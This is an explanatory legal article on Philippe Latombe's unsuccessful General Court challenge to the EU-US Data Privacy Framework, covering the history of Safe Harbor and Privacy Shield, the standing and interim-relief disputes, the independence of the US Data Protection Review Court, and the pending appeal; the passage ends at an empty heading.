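# Philippe Latombe's challenge to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework (case T-553/23)

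## The transfer framework and the case Latombe brought

In September 2023, Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, brought *Latombe v Commission* (case T-553/23) before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. He asked it to annul the European Commission decision behind the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Under the framework, US companies may receive personal data from the EU if they certify that they follow a set of privacy principles. The General Court dismissed the action on 3 September 2025. Latombe appealed to the higher court, the Court of Justice, where the case was still pending in late November 2026.

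The framework is the third of its kind. The Court of Justice struck down the first two, and most of the argument in Latombe's case is about whether the third fixes their flaws.

### Why a transfer needs a legal basis

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over data about them. It restricts transfers to countries outside the Union so that a company cannot avoid those rights by copying the data to a server abroad. The General Court of the European Union wrote in its judgment in Latombe's case, *Arrêt du Tribunal* (2025), that these rules are meant to ensure that the high level of protection continues when data leaves the Union.

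An adequacy decision is the easiest way to satisfy the rules. Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the Commission may find that a country, or a territory or sector within it, protects personal data adequately, and data may then flow there without further authorisation. Without such a decision, the sender must provide its own safeguards, usually by signing standard contractual clauses that the Commission has drafted, and the people concerned must have enforceable rights and effective remedies. The GDPR also permits some transfers with neither an adequacy decision nor these safeguards, under specified conditions. The Commission assesses the foreign legal system once, for everybody, when it makes an adequacy decision. If the sender and recipient rely on standard clauses instead, they must verify before any transfer that the destination country respects the required level of protection, and the sender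 must stop if the recipient can no longer comply.

Latombe challenged Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1795 of 10 July 2023, which declares US protection adequate only for data sent to organisations on a list that the US Department of Commerce keeps. Public and private bodies in all 27 EU member states and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can use the decision to send data to those organisations, as Pingen and Wahl (2025) point out in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*.

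"Adequate" sounds like a low bar. The Court of Justice has read it as a fairly high one. The foreign country need not offer protection identical to the EU's, but through its domestic law or its international commitments it must in fact ensure protection of fundamental rights "essentially equivalent" to what the GDPR guarantees, read together with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The country may use different means from the EU's, provided that those means prove effective in practice. (The French text of the judgment has "substantiellement équivalent", and the Court's English press releases sometimes slip into "substantially equivalent" too. No difference in meaning seems to be intended.)

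Under that test, the Commission can defend almost any difference between US and EU law by pointing out that US law need not copy EU law, but a challenger can still question whether the US safeguards work. The Court of Justice has also said that the Commission has little discretion over adequacy decisions and that judges must review them strictly, because data protection is so important to private life and a wrong decision would expose so many people. But the General Court also applied its general case law on annulment, under which it judges a decision on the facts and law as they stood on the day of adoption, here 10 July 2023. Later events therefore cannot make the decision unlawful from the start.

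### How Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield fell

The first arrangement, Safe Harbor, rested on a Commission decision of July 2000 and let US companies subscribe voluntarily to a series of data protection principles. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 about the US National Security Agency, Max Schrems, an Austrian who had used Facebook since 2008, complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to servers in the United States. He argued that American law and practice did not protect the data sufficiently against state surveillance. The Irish authority rejected the complaint, in part because the Commission had already found US data protection adequate. The dispute went to the High Court of Ireland, which asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. In that procedure, the Court of Justice answers a question of EU law and the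 national court then decides the dispute in line with the answer.

On 6 October 2015, in the judgment known as *Schrems I*, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid* (2015), the Commission had examined the scheme without finding, as the law required, that the United States itself ensures essentially equivalent protection. The scheme bound only the companies that joined it, not US authorities, and companies had to disregard its principles wherever these conflicted with national security or law enforcement. The Commission had identified no US rules that limited the resulting interference with people's rights and no effective legal protection against it. The Court also held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the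 content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, and that a law giving people no legal remedy to see, correct or erase their data compromises the essence of the right to effective judicial protection.

The Irish authority then asked Schrems to reformulate his complaint, since Facebook was now relying on standard contractual clauses. While that case was under way, the Commission adopted a replacement for Safe Harbor, the Privacy Shield, on 12 July 2016. The Irish High Court brought the Privacy Shield into the case when it sent eleven questions to the Court of Justice in May 2018. In its judgment of 16 July 2020, *Schrems II*, the Court of Justice upheld the standard clauses and invalidated the Privacy Shield.

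The Court gave two reasons for invalidating the Privacy Shield, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020). First, US law did not limit surveillance programmes to what was strictly necessary, as EU law requires of any interference with privacy. For some programmes, the Court could find no limits on the power to carry them out and no guarantees for the non-Americans they might target. Second, Europeans had no rights they could enforce in court against the US authorities. The Privacy Shield offered them an Ombudsperson instead, but the Court found no guarantee of the Ombudsperson's independence and no rule that let the Ombudsperson make decisions binding on the intelligence services.

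### The American answer and the decision of 2023

Any third arrangement had to address those two defects, and the Commission opened talks with the US government to achieve this. On 7 October 2022 the US president issued Executive Order 14086, which limits signals intelligence (the interception of electronic communications) and creates a complaint procedure for people in the EU. The Attorney General supplemented it with a regulation setting up the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC), which reviews decisions on those complaints.

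The order and the DPRC correspond quite closely to the two halves of *Schrems II*. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, the Biden White House presented the order as a direct response to the Court's concerns about proportionality, and the Commission presented the DPRC as an improvement on the old Ombudsperson, with members protected against dismissal and decisions that bind the intelligence agencies. *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025), the first reaction to the Latombe judgment from Schrems's campaign group noyb, described the new deal as "structured almost identically to the old, illegal deals". That is a fair description of the structure, since a US executive body again hears Europeans' complaints, but it omits the binding force of the DPRC's decisions, which answers one of the Court's two objections to the Ombudsperson. It is much harder to say whether the DPRC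 also answers the other objection, about independence, which Latombe made a central part of his case.

The Commission published a draft adequacy decision on 13 December 2022. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, gave its opinion on 28 February 2023, and the European Parliament passed a resolution on 11 May. A large majority of member states, including France, then voted for the draft in committee, according to the French government's reply to a written question from an opposition deputy, Arnaud Le Gall (2023), *Protection des données personnelles en Union européenne*. The government also said that, before the vote, the negotiators had clarified how the principles of necessity and proportionality would apply and had added safeguards to stop a US president from overturning the DPRC's rulings. Having voted for the text, the government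 had an interest in saying that it had improved, but the sequence of opinion, resolution and vote is a matter of record. The Commission adopted the decision on 10 July 2023.

### Who Latombe is and why he sued

Latombe represents the Vendée in the National Assembly for MoDem, a centrist party allied with President Macron. He also sits on the board of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Some reports, including Seynaeve's *Initial appeal against adequacy decision on transfer of data* for the news service Agence Europe, mistakenly call him a member of the European Parliament.

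In January 2023, before the framework was adopted, Latombe (2023) argued in a written question to the French government, *Décision d'adéquation en remplacement du Privacy Shield*, that the DPRC was not really independent because it belonged to the American executive. He added that necessity and proportionality mean very different things in EU and US law, so a decision built on Executive Order 14086 would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice, and he predicted a "Schrems III". He also wrote that every month of delay let the American internet giants consolidate their supremacy at the expense of European companies. He asked whether France would challenge the decision in court within two months of its adoption. The government's reply in March explained the committee procedure and listed its programmes for the French cloud industry, but did not answer that question. France voted for the decision,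 and Latombe sued 58 days after the Commission adopted it.

Latombe brought the case "in a personal capacity, as a simple citizen of the Union", according to a press release quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Member of French Parliament lodges first request for annulment*. The General Court described him as a French citizen who says he uses various online platforms that collect his data and transfer it to the United States. His seats in parliament and at the CNIL played no part in the action, and he had to meet the stricter conditions that EU law sets for private applicants.

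Latombe gave his reasons in the press release, dated 7 September 2023. He called the framework "a profoundly unbalanced system, constructed to the detriment of European law", and described the long history of transatlantic data deals as an "interminable soap opera". He said the framework guaranteed neither an effective remedy nor an impartial tribunal, had too few rules on automated decisions, and gave no assurance that data would be secure. He also deplored a lack of debate. A&L Goodbody, in *French lawmaker announces intention to challenge the EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, reported this as a broader complaint that the negotiation and consultation process was flawed.

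The complaint about debate is the weakest of these. The European Parliament had debated the draft and passed a resolution on it, and the data protection authorities had published a legal analysis. Latombe had made a better point in January, that even a negative opinion from those authorities does not bind the Commission. He had said the same of the member states, but the government corrected him, because an unfavourable vote in the committee can force the Commission to abandon a draft. He did not use the lack of debate as a ground for annulment.

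Botchorichvili reports in *EU-US Data Privacy Framework looks to survive its first challenge* that Latombe also went straight to the General Court because he expected a faster decision than a referral to the Court of Justice would bring. Schrems had to complain to a regulator and go through a national lawsuit before his case was referred to the Court of Justice. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets private persons, under certain conditions, skip those national stages and ask the EU courts directly to annul an EU act.

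So far the timing partly supports him. The General Court took three days less than two years to rule, whereas the Court of Justice took about two years and two months over *Schrems II*, after years of proceedings in Ireland. But the *Schrems II* ruling came from the highest court, while the ruling in Latombe's case is open to appeal. It is fairer to count from the adoption of the contested decision. The Privacy Shield lasted four years and four days before the Court of Justice struck it down. The framework would reach that age in mid-July 2027, so Latombe's route will have been quicker if the Court of Justice decides his appeal before then.

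### The five pleas and the parties

Latombe's application contained five pleas, meaning separate legal grounds for annulment:

1. The Commission infringed the EU's 1958 regulation on official languages, because the decision was available only in English.
2. The decision infringes Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, on private life and personal data, because US intelligence agencies may collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior approval from a court or an independent authority.
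3. The decision infringes Article 47 of the Charter and Article 45(2) of the GDPR, because the DPRC is not an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law.
4. The decision infringes Article 22 of the GDPR, because it does not sufficiently protect people against decisions that a company takes about them by purely automated means.
5. The decision infringes Article 32 of the GDPR, read with Article 45(2), because it does not ensure that those who handle the data in the United States have sufficient security obligations.

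Latombe dropped the language plea at the hearing. The General Court first examined the plea about the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC), then the one about surveillance, then the two about companies' use of data.

The Commission defended its decision. Ireland, where both *Schrems* cases began, and the United States, whose surveillance law was central to the dispute, intervened in support of the Commission. All three asked the court to reject the action as inadmissible or, failing that, as unfounded. Five judges of the court's Tenth Chamber, sitting in extended composition, decided the case.

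The main dates are these:

- **6 September 2023:** Latombe brought the action.
- **12 October 2023:** The President of the General Court refused to suspend the decision in the meantime, for lack of urgency, as Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025) records.
- **1 April 2025:** The General Court held its hearing.
- **3 September 2025:** The General Court dismissed the action in its entirety.
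- **31 October 2025:** Latombe appealed (case C-703/25 P). The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds, all of them about the DPRC or bulk collection.

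## The refused suspension and the dispute over standing

Latombe's action did not by itself stop data transfers. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), an EU act stays in force during a legal challenge because EU law presumes that the institutions act lawfully. The EU General Court may suspend the act under the same article or order other temporary measures under Article 279, but it explained in another case that it does so only exceptionally. Latombe asked for a suspension on 8 September 2023, two days after he sued, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *General Court of the European Union dismissed emergency suspension of lawsuit request*.

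### The test for interim relief

An applicant for interim relief must show a prima facie case, meaning arguments that look serious on a first reading, and urgency, meaning that the applicant would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the court can give its final judgment. If both conditions hold, the judge weighs the applicant's interest in a suspension against opposing interests, including the public's. According to the headnote to the EU General Court's order in *Lagardère v Commission* (2024), a merger case, the conditions are cumulative and the judge may examine them in any order. A judge who finds no urgency can therefore refuse the suspension without examining the other conditions, as the President of the General Court did in Latombe's case on 12 October 2023.

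### Why the harm Latombe alleged did not count

Latombe said that he used Microsoft 365, Google and Doctolib, a French service for booking medical appointments. He argued that his data could now reach US companies without any "additional control" on GDPR compliance, and that the US did not protect it adequately. According to *EU-US Data Privacy Framework challenge rejected by EU General Court*, a summary of the order by the law firm Freeths, the President replied that Latombe had described the framework's general effects and drawbacks without explaining what damage he would suffer personally.

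Interim relief protects the person who asks for it, so Latombe had to show why he in particular could not wait for a judgment. If the framework exposes everyone in the EU to unlawful surveillance, that may be a reason to annul the decision, but it does not meet this requirement. The rule makes interim relief hard to get in privacy cases, because people rarely find out that an intelligence agency has read their messages and can seldom describe the damage in advance. But Latombe also left out evidence and details that he could have supplied. He had not shown that his use of the three services led to any transfer under the framework and, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, had not specified what kinds of data he meant. That is a little surprising, since data about a person's medical appointments is highly sensitive.

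The other transfer tools weakened his request further. Companies could already send data to the United States with standard contractual clauses, under Article 46 of the GDPR, or in some situations under the exceptions in Article 49. Wiggin's *European court rejects EU-US Data Privacy Framework (“DPF”) challenge* attributes to the Commission the argument that Latombe had not explained how the framework left him worse off than those routes did. Freeths and another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, present the existence of other routes as part of the court's own reasoning, so the President seems to have accepted the point. (In Freeths' version, Latombe had not shown that he could not use standard clauses himself. That cannot be quite right, because the companies that send and receive the data sign those clauses and their users do not.)

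The argument is good but limited. A suspension would have sent companies back to standard contractual clauses, and US agencies could still have demanded the same data from the same providers. The limits in Executive Order 14086 apply whichever transfer tool a company uses. Latombe would have regained only the check on US law that companies must make before relying on the clauses, which may be what he meant by "additional control". To show urgency, he would still have had to identify a transfer of his own data that this check would have prevented.

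The President held that even a particularly serious prima facie case does not make up for a lack of urgency, except, as Mondaq reports, in very limited circumstances. This follows from the purpose of the test, since a strong case makes the applicant more likely to win but does not show that the judgment will come too late.

The President did not decide whether the request was admissible, whether Latombe's arguments had any merit or where the balance of interests lay. The order gives no hint of whether the General Court considered the framework obviously invalid, because a judge who thought it plainly unlawful would still have had to ask about urgency. The German law firm Loschelder nonetheless saw a first hint in the order that the Court did not, though it acknowledged in *US-Datentransfer* (2023) that interim relief is hard to obtain.

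### Amazon's short-lived suspension

Fifteen days earlier, the same President, Marc van der Woude, had granted part of a request from Amazon. *Amazon v DSA* (Lemoine, 2023) describes that case as one of the first legal challenges to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission had designated Amazon a "very large online platform" in April 2023, which brought extra duties, including publishing a repository of the advertisements in its store. According to Lawyers Week, the repository had to include each advertisement's content, the advertiser, the dates, the main targeting parameters and the number of people reached.

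Amazon objected that the repository would reveal confidential business information. Van der Woude suspended the duty to publish it, although Amazon still had to compile it. He refused to suspend a separate duty to offer shoppers recommendations that do not rely on profiling. Amazon had provided what Latombe's request lacked. The Commission's decision named Amazon, the company could identify the information it would have to disclose, and information cannot be made secret again once it is published.

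The suspension lasted six months. The Commission appealed (case C-639/23 P(R)), and on 27 March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside because the Commission had not had the chance to answer some of Amazon's arguments. He then decided the request himself. According to a press release from the CJEU, the EU's court system, he found Amazon's argument about its fundamental rights serious enough at first sight, and thought that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm without a suspension. He still rejected the request on the balance of interests, because a suspension might have delayed the aims of the DSA for years and he gave those aims more weight than Amazon's material interests.

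Latombe would have faced the same difficulty even if he had proved urgency. The court would have had to weigh his interests against those of every company that had begun to rely on the framework, and against the Commission's interest in keeping its decision in force.

### Who may challenge an EU act directly

The refusal did not end the main action, but *In the Shadow of the European Court of Justice* (Propp, 2023) noted five weeks later that the court had yet to address whether Latombe had standing to bring it. Article 263 TFEU lets member states and the main EU institutions challenge an EU act without showing a personal stake. Private persons can challenge an act addressed to somebody else if it concerns them directly and individually. They can also challenge a "regulatory act" (an act of general application that did not go through the EU's legislative procedure) without showing individual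 concern, provided it concerns them directly and does not entail implementing measures.

Individual concern is very hard to prove. The test comes from a 1963 judgment on a challenge by Plaumann, a German clementine importer, to the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the duty on clementines. The Court of Justice held that an act concerns somebody individually only if it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them, or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, and so singles them out as it would an addressee. Plaumann did not meet this test because importing clementines is a business that anyone can take up.

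Theodore Christakis, a professor of international and European law in Grenoble, argued in a panel discussion, Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Future of the EU-U.S. DPF* (2025), that anybody can use Microsoft 365 and that nothing distinguishes Latombe from millions of other users whose data companies handle. Latombe's seat in the French parliament would probably not have helped him if he had relied on it. In June 2023 the General Court dismissed an action by René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament, against rules that temporarily included nuclear energy and gas in the EU's list of sustainable activities. Agence Europe's *An MEP does not have standing to bring an action for annulment* (2023) reports that the court held that individual members, unlike the Parliament itself, cannot challenge such an act.

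Latombe's realistic hope of standing is therefore the exception for regulatory acts. The Commission adopted the adequacy decision outside the legislative procedure, and anybody who sends data to a certified company may use it, so it probably qualifies as a regulatory act. Latombe can also argue that it entails no implementing measures, since data may flow without further authorisation. He would still have to show direct concern, meaning that the decision changes his legal position without a further choice by somebody else.

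Christakis thinks Latombe fails on this point as well. The framework permits transfers but does not require them, and a company can still use standard contractual clauses or keep the data in Europe. On this view, any harm to Latombe depends on a company's commercial choice, so the decision does not affect him directly.

The 1985 judgment in *Piraiki-Patraiki* offers a partial answer. The Commission had authorised France to restrict imports of Greek cotton yarn. France was free not to use the permission, but the Court of Justice still found that the decision directly concerned the Greek exporters, because there was no serious doubt that France would use it. Companies plainly use the framework too, since more than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. But Latombe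 has to connect the adequacy decision with his own data, and he did not produce that evidence when he asked for the suspension. If the services he uses send his data under standard clauses, it is hard to see how the adequacy decision affects him directly.

### How the General Court passed over the objection

The Commission formally objected to the admissibility of the action on 1 December 2023. The final judgment, the EU General Court's *Latombe/Commission* (2025), records three arguments: Latombe had no standing, he had no interest in bringing the case, and the part of the decision he attacked was inseparable from the rest. An applicant has an "interest" if winning would bring them some personal benefit. The third argument relies on the rule that a court can annul part of an act only if the rest can stand without it. That argument is much weaker if Latombe was attacking the whole decision,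 and the court read his action as, in substance, a request to annul all of it.

The court did not rule on any of the three arguments. It held that an EU judge may dismiss an action on the merits without first deciding whether it is admissible, if the good administration of justice justifies this in the circumstances. The rule comes from *Council v Boehringer*, a 2002 judgment of the Court of Justice. The General Court found all of Latombe's remaining pleas unfounded, so his action failed whether or not he had the right to sue.

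Christakis accuses the court of stretching the rule. He thinks *Boehringer* is meant for obvious cases, where a judge can reject weak arguments faster than resolve a difficult question of admissibility. In *Latombe* the court wrote almost 190 paragraphs, many of them on American law, which took far more work than a ruling on standing would have. He calls this a "paradox of judicial economy" and suspects that the judges wanted to settle the substance of an important case quickly.

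He is right about the work. But the rule, as the court stated it, is not limited to hopeless cases, and the court had a decent practical reason to use it here. If it had dismissed the case for lack of standing, thousands of companies would still not have known whether their transfers were lawful. The drawback is that nobody yet knows whether an ordinary user can challenge an adequacy decision directly in the EU courts.

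### Whether the appeal could fail on standing

Christakis predicts that the Court of Justice will end the case on the question of standing. Standing is a matter of public policy in EU law, so the Court can raise it even if the parties do not, and he thinks it must. He argues that if the Court finds that Latombe had no right to sue, it has no power to address the framework's validity, and any comment on it would be a "disguised advisory opinion".

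The other two speakers on the Cross-Border Data Forum panel expected the Court to reach the merits. Joe Jones, research director of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that the Court sees itself as a guardian of data protection and would not dismiss such an important case over standing. He thought that if many member states intervened, this would only confirm how much was at stake. Propp believed that the Court would be eager to address the merits, though aware of the risk of another transatlantic crisis.

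Jones and Propp may well be right about what the judges want, but in these remarks neither explained how Latombe meets the test. Christakis has the stronger legal argument, at least until Latombe shows that his own data is transferred under the framework. Under *Boehringer*, the Court of Justice could conceivably reject Latombe's arguments without deciding on standing, although Christakis thinks this highly improbable. The Court could not annul the decision without first finding that Latombe was entitled to challenge it.

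Schrems did not have to pass the Plaumann test, because his challenges reached the Court of Justice through the Irish courts. Christakis considers this the proper route for such cases, and Wiggin notes that Latombe, too, could still complain to his national authority. This route depends on a national judge being willing to refer the question.

A win for Latombe on standing could make it harder for others to challenge the framework through national courts. In *TWD*, a 1994 judgment, the Court of Justice held that people who could without doubt have challenged an EU decision directly, but missed the two-month deadline, cannot challenge it later through a national court. If every user of an American platform clearly had standing, the Commission might use *TWD* against a future litigant who, like Max Schrems, goes through a national court.

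### The language plea, the costs and the appeal

Latombe's plea on languages relied on Articles 3 and 4 of the 1958 regulation. These require the EU institutions to write to a member state, or to a person there, in that state's language, and to draft acts of general application in all the official languages. The decision appeared in the other languages on 20 September 2023, two weeks after he sued, which largely resolved his complaint. He withdrew the plea at the hearing, and the judgment gives no reason for the withdrawal.

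In the EU courts, the losing party pays the winner's costs if the winner asks for them. The General Court ordered Latombe to pay the Commission's costs as well as his own, including the costs of his failed request for a suspension. Ireland and the United States had to pay their own costs. The judgment does not set an amount.

According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, Latombe is asking the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the adequacy decision or, failing that, to send the case back to the General Court. None of his four grounds of appeal concerns standing, because the General Court did not rule against him on it.

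An Advocate General, who is a member of the Court, may give an opinion proposing a solution to the judges before they rule. The judges usually follow such opinions, but Jones warned that they have ruled the opposite way in data transfer cases. He also doubted whether as many member states would intervene for the Commission as in earlier cases. On 19 November 2026 Duball reported that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling. News coverage since then appears to mention no hearing date, opinion or judgment.

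## Whether the US redress body is an independent court

Latombe argued that the DPRC is not an independent and impartial tribunal "previously established by law", as Article 47 of the Charter requires. He called it a para-judicial body dependent on the executive. The Court of Justice had already rejected the DPRC's predecessor, the Ombudsperson, in *Schrems II*. If the DPRC fails the same test, the framework is very probably invalid too.

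### A complaint from France

Somebody in France who thinks a US intelligence agency has unlawfully obtained their data can complain to the CNIL, which forwards the complaint to the US authorities. Under the rules that the EU General Court set out, they must describe the data they reasonably believe went to the United States and how it got there. They must also name the US bodies they suspect, if they know them, explain why they think those bodies broke US law, and state the remedy they want. They do not have to prove that an agency collected the data, which hardly anybody could do.

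The complaint goes first to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer (CLPO), an official in the office of the US Director of National Intelligence. The CLPO decides whether an agency broke the applicable US law and, if so, can order a remedy that the agency must carry out.

The complainant or the agencies may then ask the DPRC to review the CLPO's decision. The Justice Department's privacy office picks three DPRC judges by rotation, at least one of whom must have prior experience as a judge. This panel re-examines the whole case, can ask for more information and must follow the US Supreme Court's case law. It decides in writing, by majority, and can replace the CLPO's decision with its own. Neither the agencies nor the rest of the US government can overturn the result.

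The complainant does not see the classified file, but a special advocate does. The Attorney General appoints these advocates for renewable two-year terms. They must be experienced lawyers from outside the executive. The advocate must make sure that the panel hears the complainant's side, but is not the complainant's lawyer.

At the end, the complainant receives a standard answer through the CNIL: the review either found no violation or led to an order requiring appropriate remediation. Executive Order 14086 prescribes the same answer in both cases, so the complainant cannot tell whether they won, or even whether an agency ever held their data. The General Court did not discuss this when it rejected Latombe's plea about the DPRC. (French law is not much more generous at the first stage. The national commission that oversees intelligence surveillance tells complainants only that it has made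 the necessary checks, though they can then go to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.)

No DPRC ruling on a complaint appears to be publicly known, but the reviews involve classified material, so people may have complained without the public knowing.

### Whether the judges are free of the executive

Latombe objected that the CLPO works for the Director of National Intelligence, and that this compromises the independence of the DPRC, which reviews the CLPO's decisions. The General Court called the CLPO's independence irrelevant, because the DPRC exists to correct the CLPO and looks at each case afresh. That seems right, since independent courts routinely hear appeals against officials' decisions. The court added that the Director can dismiss the CLPO only for good cause and may not obstruct or improperly influence the CLPO's work.

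His objection to the appointment of the DPRC's judges is more serious. The Attorney General appoints at least six judges for renewable four-year terms, using the criteria for federal judges. They must be practising lawyers with experience of privacy and national security law, and at least half must have previously been judges. Nobody who has worked for the executive in the previous two years is eligible, and judges may not hold another government post while they serve. Only the Attorney General can dismiss them, and only for misconduct, malfeasance, a breach of security, neglect of duty or incapacity.

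Before appointing a judge, the Attorney General must consult the Secretary of Commerce, the Director of National Intelligence and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an agency that oversees US intelligence work. Latombe concentrated on the PCLOB, which he said depends on the executive. The General Court replied that the PCLOB sits within the executive but that its founding statute makes it independent. The President appoints its five members, with the Senate's approval, to fixed six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

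Latombe objected to the wrong body, the PCLOB, which the Attorney General only has to consult before appointing the judges. The Attorney General is a member of the President's cabinet and heads the department that includes the FBI, one of the agencies a complaint might concern. The General Court relied on a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights under which the executive may appoint judges if they are free from pressure once in office. This is a fair answer on appointment, but the court mentioned that terms are renewable without considering whether a judge hoping for a second term is free from pressure.

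The Attorney General's regulation exempts DPRC judges from "day-to-day supervision", and Latombe argued that this allows other kinds of supervision. The court answered in one paragraph that Executive Order 14086 forbids the Attorney General and the intelligence agencies to obstruct the DPRC or influence it improperly, and that the judges are protected against dismissal. The court did not mention the President, who is the Attorney General's superior.

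According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, Latombe argues in his first ground of appeal that the General Court made a manifest error of assessment, erred in law, gave insufficient reasons and distorted the evidence when it held that the rules on appointing and dismissing the judges do not undermine the DPRC's independence. Appeals to the Court of Justice cover only points of law, and EU judges generally treat the content of foreign law as a fact. To challenge the General Court's account of the American rules, he must therefore show that it distorted the evidence by plainly misreading them.

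### A court that Congress did not create

The General Court accepted that the Attorney General, not Congress, created the DPRC. It also cited case law that appears unfavourable to the Commission. Under that case law, the words "previously established by law" are meant to leave the organisation of the courts to the legislature rather than to the executive's discretion.

The court still ruled against Latombe. It inferred from several European judgments on the appointment of judges that the form of a tribunal's founding text matters less than whether the text guarantees independence, above all from the executive. It then applied the adequacy test of essential equivalence. The court noted that the Attorney General had statutory power to issue the regulation, had delegated to the DPRC the power to rule on these complaints, and could not rule on them while the DPRC existed. Under US Supreme Court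 precedent, the regulation binds the executive while it remains in force.

The principle is the weaker part of this reasoning. The judgments behind it dealt with disputed appointments to courts that legislatures had set up. They show that a flaw in an appointment does not always disqualify a court, but they do not show that the executive may create one. The court's reasoning on the adequacy test is stronger. In *Schrems II*, the Court of Justice required redress before a "body" with guarantees essentially equivalent to those in Article 47, but did not require that body to belong to the judiciary. However, the DPRC's guarantees last only as long as the executive chooses to keep them, and the case law was meant to exclude that discretion.

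In his second ground of appeal, Latombe argues that the court erred in law by holding that the text establishing the DPRC need only contain sufficient safeguards, whatever its formal nature. This is purely a question of law and probably the stronger of his two grounds on the DPRC.

### What Latombe did not dispute

In this part of the judgment, the General Court noted seven times that nobody had disputed the facts it was relying on. Six of those times, it was citing recitals of the Commission's decision, on matters such as the appointment of the judges, the full review of each case and the binding force of the rulings. Joe Jones said on the Cross-Border Data Forum panel that the court "really does cleave very closely" to the Commission's findings.

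The court tested Latombe's arguments against the Commission's account of American law but did not test much of the account itself. This was not improper, because a court need not investigate what the parties agree on, but it limits what the judgment proves. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, suggests that the outcome may reflect the weakness of Latombe's arguments more than the strength of the framework.

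The court's account of one undisputed point, the PCLOB's annual review, looks slightly too generous. The court wrote that the PCLOB must check every year whether the CLPO and the DPRC have met their deadlines, had access to all the necessary information and applied the safeguards, and whether the agencies have obeyed their decisions. But the PCLOB says the order "encouraged" it to carry out an annual review.

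### Judging the framework as it stood in July 2023

The General Court assessed the DPRC's independence as of 10 July 2023, the day the Commission adopted the adequacy decision. It took the rule that a decision is reviewed as of its adoption date from judgments in competition cases. On that date the DPRC had rules but no judges, and the Attorney General appointed the first ones that November.

Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, objects that the Court of Justice has instead assessed adequacy decisions on the situation at the time of the legal challenge. Allioui cites no passage in support, but in paragraph 77 of *Schrems I* the Court of Justice held that a review of an adequacy decision's validity must also take account of circumstances that arose after its adoption. The General Court cited paragraphs 74 and 78 of that judgment when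 it set out the test for adequacy, but not paragraph 77.

The two may be reconcilable, because *Schrems I* came from a national court many years after the Commission adopted the decision, whereas a direct action must begin within about two months. But the Court of Justice did not limit its statement to references from national courts, and the General Court did not explain why that statement should not apply. None of Latombe's four grounds of appeal challenges the date rule, so the Court of Justice may never rule on it.

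The General Court relied instead on the Commission to deal with later changes in US law and practice, which Article 3 of the adequacy decision requires it to monitor continuously. If the Commission has evidence that protection is no longer adequate, it must inform the US authorities and, if necessary, suspend, amend, repeal or narrow the decision.

The Commission has a real duty here, but it also negotiated the framework and is defending it in court. A private person who thinks the Commission is too slow has no easy way to sue it for inaction. The more realistic route is a complaint to a national authority, followed by a reference from a national court to the Court of Justice, whose judges could consider later events under *Schrems I*. Nash expects somebody to bring such a case before the end of President Trump's second term and thinks the judges could examine how the DPRC works in practice.

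### The removals at the PCLOB

Early in 2025, Trump removed two members of the PCLOB, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, without giving a cause. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also left. Nash counts her among those dismissed, while The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes her departure as already planned. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican. LeBlanc said in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs three members to conduct business. Williams can issue statements in her own name but not board reports.

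LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in an *Order* of May 2025 a federal district court declared their dismissals unlawful and void. The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended that ruling on 1 July because it thought the government was likely to win. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the court reasoned that the President can remove officers of this rank at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, and that the PCLOB's statute does not. The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued for protecting the board's independence.

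The date rule excludes the dismissals themselves from Latombe's case, but it is harder to exclude the question of whether the law protected PCLOB members from dismissal, because the board's statute was already in force in July 2023. The General Court inferred the board's independence from its members' fixed terms, qualifications and party balance, and mentioned no rule against dismissing them. If the D.C. Circuit's preliminary view is correct, there never was such a rule, and Latombe's view of the PCLOB was more accurate than the General Court accepted.

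The damage to the DPRC is more limited. Its judges can decide complaints without the PCLOB, and other rules protect them from dismissal, but oversight is weaker. The privacy group EPIC points out that the PCLOB is almost the only body overseeing the redress mechanism, and the General Court counted this supervision among the DPRC's guarantees. In April 2026 Williams published a report in support of Section 702, the US law that lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "a BethCLOB report" in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

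The Commission has not treated the board's condition as a reason to suspend the framework. According to the PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, Williams met Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible, on 20 July 2026 to discuss the board's continuing role under Executive Order 14086.

### Trump v. Slaughter

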